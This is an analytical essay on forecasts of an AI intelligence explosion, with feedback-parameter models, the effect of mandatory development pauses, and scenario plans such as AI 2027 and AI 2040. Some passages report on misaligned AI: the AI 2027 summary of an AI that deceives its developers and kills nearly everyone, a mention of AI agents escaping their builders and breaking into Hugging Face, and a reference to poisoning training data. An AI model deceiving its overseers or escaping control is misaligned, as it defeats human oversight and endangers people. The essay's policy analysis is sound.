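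Psychologists call one source of such resistance reactance. According to the theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom want it more and try to get it back. This is the opposite of the sweet lemons response. Which response is stronger may depend on how final the loss seems, since people have more reason to fight a decision that somebody can still reverse. If so, calling AI inevitable would work best on people who already feel powerless, and might anger those who don't.

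Jedlička sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes outside AI companies, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI use. He expects conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people who lose work or independence because of it. The second group may include many skilled professionals, who he thinks may be better able to organise than workers displaced by earlier technologies were.

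Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging for anyone who wants to stop AI. The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

The idea of a social singularity is hard to test because it fits every outcome, whether AI speeds up, slows down or stops after people become alarmed. Jedlička offers it as a way to imagine more possible futures rather than as a forecast. It is useful for that, because writers who describe people passively losing control of their society to AI tend to forget that people organise, strike and vote.

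The calls for a slowdown in 2026 partly fit his description, since they came well before AI had passed any agreed threshold. But the same expectation also drew enormous sums into data centres, and by December it had done more to speed AI up than to slow it.

### A belief can feed itself and still be true

Even if critics could prove that executives profit from the inevitability thesis, it might still be correct. The profit motive would only be a reason to look for other evidence. Fisher and Severini go further, suggesting that AGI could become inevitable partly because enough powerful competitors believe it is.

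A simple equation shows how that could happen. Let *b* be the probability that people assign to advanced AI arriving by some date, and *p* the actual probability. Suppose that

*p* = *p*₀ + *kb*,

where *p*₀ is what the probability would be if everyone thought advanced AI impossible by then, and *k* measures how much belief adds through investment, haste and resignation. People's belief is accurate when *b* = *p*, which gives *b* = *p*₀/(1 − *k*).

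If *p*₀ is 40% and *k* is 0.5, the accurate belief is 80%. People who say that advanced AI is 80% likely are then right, but they have doubled the probability by believing it. They would also be right if *p*₀ were 80% and *k* were zero, but then their belief would have no effect. So nobody can infer from the forecast's accuracy how much the belief contributed. If the prophecy provokes resistance, as Jedlička thinks it might, *k* is negative. With *p*₀ at 90% and *k* at −0.5, the accurate belief is 60%.

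Nobody has measured *k* for AI. In the hearings and essays, some influential people talk as if *p* were high. The experiments on elections and tuition suggest that *k* could be above zero, but they don't establish how far above. Measuring it would require a case in which people's beliefs changed while the technology and the money stayed the same.

The American atomic bomb and missile programmes both continued after officials learned that the rival they feared was barely competing. If AI is similar, persuading people that it isn't inevitable would have made more difference in 2015, when Sam Altman was looking for OpenAI's first researchers, than it would now.

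## What forecasts of AI takeoff assume about human decisions

How much people can still change depends partly on how long takeoff lasts, meaning the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasted twenty years, governments would have time to negotiate, legislate and correct their mistakes, but if it lasted only one, nearly everything would depend on decisions people had already made. Forecasters' estimates of its length differ by decades. Much of the disagreement is technical, but every forecaster also makes guesses about what people will do, and doesn't always mention them.

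### Where the decisions are

AI research depends on people to pay for it and to decide how many chips to make, who may buy them and what to run on them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how many AI systems a single company could run as researchers. Chan's co-authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They estimated that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) a day. An AI system generates roughly 500,000 tokens in doing a researcher's day of work, so those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

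The estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers assumes that AI is as good as an expert and costs no more to run than it does today. But OpenAI also needs those chips to serve its customers. It would have to turn all of them away to reach 20 million, and it would probably choose to run fewer.

A company also decides how much research to hand over to AI. Anthropic reports that AI working under only broad human supervision did 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26% by August. Better models explain part of that rise, but managers also had to stop checking every step. If a law required a person to approve each experiment, the share would stay low no matter how good the models became.

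Deployment is a separate decision. The speed of research depends on how soon a company uses a new model internally, while the effect on everyone else depends more on when the company sells the model and whether hospitals, banks and armies choose to use it.

Forecasters often include all these decisions in a single trend. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. This length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend and tentatively conclude that by mid-2028 AI could handle research projects lasting several months. Investors paid for the past progress, so anyone who extends the trend is also predicting that they will keep paying.

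### How AI research could speed itself up

Good's intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Economists and AI forecasters study this with the software feedback parameter, *r*.

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, and let *R* be the total research effort that has gone into it so far. Then *r* is the number of times *S* doubles for each doubling of *R*. If both start at 1,

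*S* = *R*^*r*.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more AI researchers, or faster ones, on the same chips. The effort added each month is then proportional to *S*. It follows that:

1. To double *S*, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling of *S* therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.
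3. But the software is now twice as good, so AI supplies that effort twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as the one before.

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

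Good ideas can get harder to find even when *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling needs 59% more effort than the last, but progress still speeds up because the AI workforce grows by 100% in the meantime.

### What a three-month wait would do

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 1.5, that the first doubling takes six months, and that each new generation of AI is twice as good as the last. Each doubling then takes about 79% as long as the one before, so the first four take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months, and the tenth takes about three weeks. After all ten, which take 26 months in total, the software is about a thousand times as good as at the start.

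If a developer stops work for three months before each new generation, roughly the longest wait that Amodei proposed, the ten waits add 30 months and the ten doublings take 56 months. A rival that doesn't wait finishes its tenth doubling when the waiting developer has finished only three. The rival's software is then seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as good.

If *r* is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, and a wait matters much less:

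| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings without waiting | 26 months | About 27 years |
| Ten doublings with a three-month wait for each | 56 months | About 29 years |
| Doublings the waiting developer has finished when its rival finishes ten | 3 | 9 |
| Rival's advantage | 128-fold | Twofold |

A wait of fixed length therefore slows progress most when the technical delays are shortest, but developers are also most tempted to skip it then. When *r* is 1.5, the wait before the first generation is half as long as the work that follows, so skipping it would put a developer half a generation ahead. Skipping the three-month wait before the eighth generation would give a developer time for three more doublings, which would make its software eight times as good. An agreement to wait would be easiest to keep at the start, when it slows progress least. Near the end, inspectors who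 came every three months would arrive too late to prevent such a lead.

The example exaggerates how much waiting would slow research, because Amodei would let companies continue with older models. It also assumes that the developer can't avoid the rule, whereas a real company might put three doublings into one new model and wait only once. A limit on how much AI may improve in a given period would prevent this, and Chan and colleagues list such limits among the options for governments. Somebody would then have to measure how much better a model is, which is harder than counting days.

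### Why a minimum delay changes the kind of growth

Without any waits, the doublings in the example get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 29 months. The curve would become vertical at a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. A three-month wait for each generation rules out such a date, because every hundred generations would take at least 300 months.

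The philosopher Toby Ord proves this in general in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). AI improves in steps, since people or machines have to design, train and test each system before it can help with the next. Ord thinks the usual equations are misleading because they treat this improvement as continuous. He calls the time each step takes the generation time. Capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough that infinitely many steps fit into a finite period. If the generation time has a minimum, capability can still grow faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date, however large each step is.

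Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to be able to bring the generation time close to zero. Some improvements, such as rewriting the instructions around a model, take seconds. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate for a while, settle into steady exponential growth at machine speed, and eventually level off.

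Physical delays therefore set a minimum generation time, and a law could set a higher one. Ord mentions speed limits and enforced pauses as possible restrictions, and suggests making companies report their generation times. But people could lose control of AI long before progress became infinitely fast. As he points out, if AI made research ten times as fast and then stopped speeding it up, a decade of progress would still arrive every year.

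### How well anyone knows *r*

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three branches of AI research. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get an *r* of about 1.4, and assume that training efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. They calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 17 months of full automation.

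That calculation also depends on how much adding researchers speeds up progress, as well as on *r*. In the averages they use, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it would less than double the speed, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If it exactly doubled the speed and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. That would still be very fast, but the difference of about six months is twice as long as one of Amodei's waits.

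The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain. For two of the three branches, the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Across all three branches, the estimates range from 0.38 to 3.2. At 0.38, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last, and at 3.2, about 62% as long.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each branch. Companies were also buying far more computing power in the years studied, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from more chips. In that case, *r* would be lower if the supply of chips stayed fixed. The estimates also leave out some kinds of progress, such as improvements made after a model's main training, so the true value of *r* could be higher.

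Researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. If small experiments are informative enough, it might. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula that economists use for inputs that need each other. With chips *K*, research labour *L* and equal weights, the pace of progress is

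(½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

*ρ* measures how easily one input replaces the other. If *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, the pace rises to at most 32 times its starting level when *ρ* is −0.2, and at most doubles when *ρ* is −1. Epoch AI, which published Ho and Whitfill's work, said it knew of no good estimate of *ρ* for AI research.

People can also control access to chips. If the ceiling is low, a company can raise it only by buying more chips, and governments can restrict how many it buys. If the ceiling is very high, limiting chips but not their use might slow AI development very little.

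Training is another bottleneck. The largest runs can take three months or more, while the last doublings in the example above take a few weeks. To come close to that pace, developers would have to train much faster or keep improving the same model after its main training. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either method can go.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI might reach roughly human intelligence, but doubts that it would then become many times more intelligent in a short time. That would require growth in intelligence to keep accelerating until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and that its best-known philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, have not supplied it.

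His main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they approved less than one. Chipmakers kept to Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only by spending enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

These examples are a good reply to anyone who simply extends a curve, but they don't show that *r* is below 1. The parameter already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Chip companies also had to hire people, and better chips did not increase the number of people. Thorstad's argument that growth has to be sustained is stronger. Even if *r* is 1.4 today, nobody has measured what it will be after ten doublings. Ord makes the same point mathematically, and Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1.

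Thorstad also questions whether the quantity that is growing is intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Similarly, software that is a thousand times as efficient may only do the same work with a thousandth of the computing power. Ord says that many of the recent models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than intelligence. Such an explosion might transform the economy without producing AI that is far more intelligent than humans.

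Thorstad warns that rapid growth often levels off, and his best example is world population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to population data, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion. But growth slowed largely because people decided to have fewer children, not because the planet had run out of room. A forecast based only on the biological limits on reproduction would therefore also have been wrong about 2026.

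### Models with nobody in them

Some models of the singularity have the same omission. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) describes AI that grows exponentially while human engineers improve it. Once its intelligence matches theirs, it takes over the work of improving itself, and its growth rate becomes proportional to the square of its intelligence. If human intelligence starts at a hundred times that of AI and processors double in speed every 18 months, then in this model AI reaches human level after about ten years and its intelligence becomes infinite about two years later.

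He offers these numbers only as an illustration, but even a 100,000-fold error in his estimate of the gap between people and machines would move the date by less than 25 years. The model leaves out the possibility that people will run out of money, pass a law or decide not to let AI take over the engineering. The last of these would prevent the singularity altogether.

Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025) openly leave people out of their model, in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach the singularity. In a passage that Jedlička quotes, they write that the model "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions", with limited resources as the only exception. Jedlička calls this assumption highly unlikely in the real world. He is right if someone reads the model as a forecast. But a study of what self-improvement could do if nobody interfered needs the assumption, just as a physicist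 may leave out air resistance. It is a mistake to treat the resulting date as a prediction of when the singularity will happen.

### Two scenarios by the same team

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, puts human decisions at the centre of its work. Its first scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 as the team's best guess about the following years. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and its AI appears to be working against it. The scenario then splits depending on whether the company and the government carry on or slow down.

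If they carry on, the AI deceives them and eventually kills nearly everyone. If they slow down, according to TBPN Digest's *ai 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), the United States pools its computing power and gives outsiders oversight of the company. OpenBrain also switches to an AI whose reasoning people can read. The superintelligence it builds obeys a committee of company leaders and officials, and the United States makes a deal with China. Superintelligence arrives in both endings, so the decision affects what form it takes much more than when it arrives.

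Part of the *AI 2027* forecast has held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, helped write *AI 2027* and isn't a neutral judge. But AI went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code in January 2025 to most of it by May 2026, which is good evidence for his claim.

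AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what its writers think governments should do. They call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries build AI slowly and safely. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, said the change should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

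Even in the slow scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. A ten-year delay could therefore still involve a bigger economic change than any in history.

The plan is weakest on politics. One reader who admired it told the AI Futures Project that the plan assumes American leaders will accept the idea of a race to superintelligence by 2028, and asked why the government wouldn't simply take over the companies. Leaders who believed that a private firm was about to build something so dangerous might well prefer taking over the firm to supervising it.

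The programmer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, objects to the whole approach in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). He points out that a factory needs three months to make a chip, even though people are barely involved, and that no amount of intelligence makes a cargo ship go faster. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeoff in hardware, but a weaker reason to doubt one in software, since a company can run an improved model on the chips it already owns. Hotz also dislikes the plan, which he regards as a route to world government.

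These forecasts and plans leave very different amounts to human choice:

| Forecast or plan | What people do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov | Hand over the engineering when AI matches them | AI becomes infinite after about 12 years |
| Ishizaki and Sugiyama | Nothing that interferes | AI improves itself until the singularity |
| Chan and colleagues' calculation | Let AI do all AI research, with about the same chips | Progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months |
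| *AI 2027* | Either carry on or slow down | Superintelligence soon in both cases, with very different results |
| *AI 2040* | Agree on a slowdown and check that everyone keeps to it | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

By the end of 2026, several well-known forecasters were predicting earlier dates than before. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

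Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects a longer wait but has also moved his forecast earlier. In the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu put human-level AI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

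Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. A computer can check a proof, so AI can learn from millions of its own attempts. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. AI research lies in between. A program can measure whether a new training method is more efficient, but it can't so easily measure whether a line of research is worth five years' work.

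Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. On this view, millions of employers, doctors, judges and officials will make the decisions that matter most, rather than a few laboratories. This is persuasive about ordinary uses of AI, because a hospital can take years to adopt a tool that works. It is less reassuring about a system that escapes from the company that built it, since that system could act without anyone adopting or deploying it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did.

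### The same year for different reasons

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and the second AI Futures scenario, *AI 2040*, coincidentally gives the same year for superintelligence. Erdil's forecast is unconditional, meaning that it already allows for everything people might do. The date in *AI 2040* applies only if governments adopt the plan. If they don't, the scenario's date is 2030, while Erdil would have little reason to change his.

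One can turn conditional forecasts into an unconditional one by weighting each by how likely its condition is. Suppose a forecaster thinks that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by 2032 if governments make no deal and a 10% chance if they do. If a deal is 25% likely, the overall chance is

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 10% = 62.5%.

Dates are harder to combine, because their average can be a year when superintelligence isn't expected in either case. For somebody who gives the plan a 30% chance and believes both of its dates, 2030 and 2040, the weighted average is 2033. It would be more informative to say that superintelligence will probably arrive in 2030 but that governments have some chance of delaying it by a decade.

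A forecaster who publishes only the 62.5% may also change the probability. If publication alarms enough officials to raise the chance of a deal to 75%, the overall chance falls to 27.5%. Superintelligence then probably doesn't arrive by 2032, and critics will say the forecaster was wrong, although both conditional forecasts may have been right. Publication could also make superintelligence more likely, if it leads investors to spend more or a government to abandon the talks. Hotz thinks many parts of *AI 2027* were self-fulfilling. He doesn't say how to tell a self-fulfilling prediction from one that was merely accurate, and companies had strong commercial reasons to build at least the coding agents without the forecast.

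Policy can also change faster than a long forecast allows for. Kokotajlo told Lawfare why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. Two months after the plan appeared, the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown. By December members of Congress had proposed three laws, so a forecast that treated policy as fixed in July would have needed redoing.

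This makes forecasts of takeoff difficult to score. If 2030 passes without superintelligence, believers in a fast takeoff and sceptics can still disagree about whether regulation delayed it or it was never close. Forecasters could settle some of this by also predicting things that a law would affect less, such as how much each doubling of research effort improves software, or how much of a project AI can do without help. AI companies hold most of that information. Chan and colleagues want governments to require them to report it, including how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.
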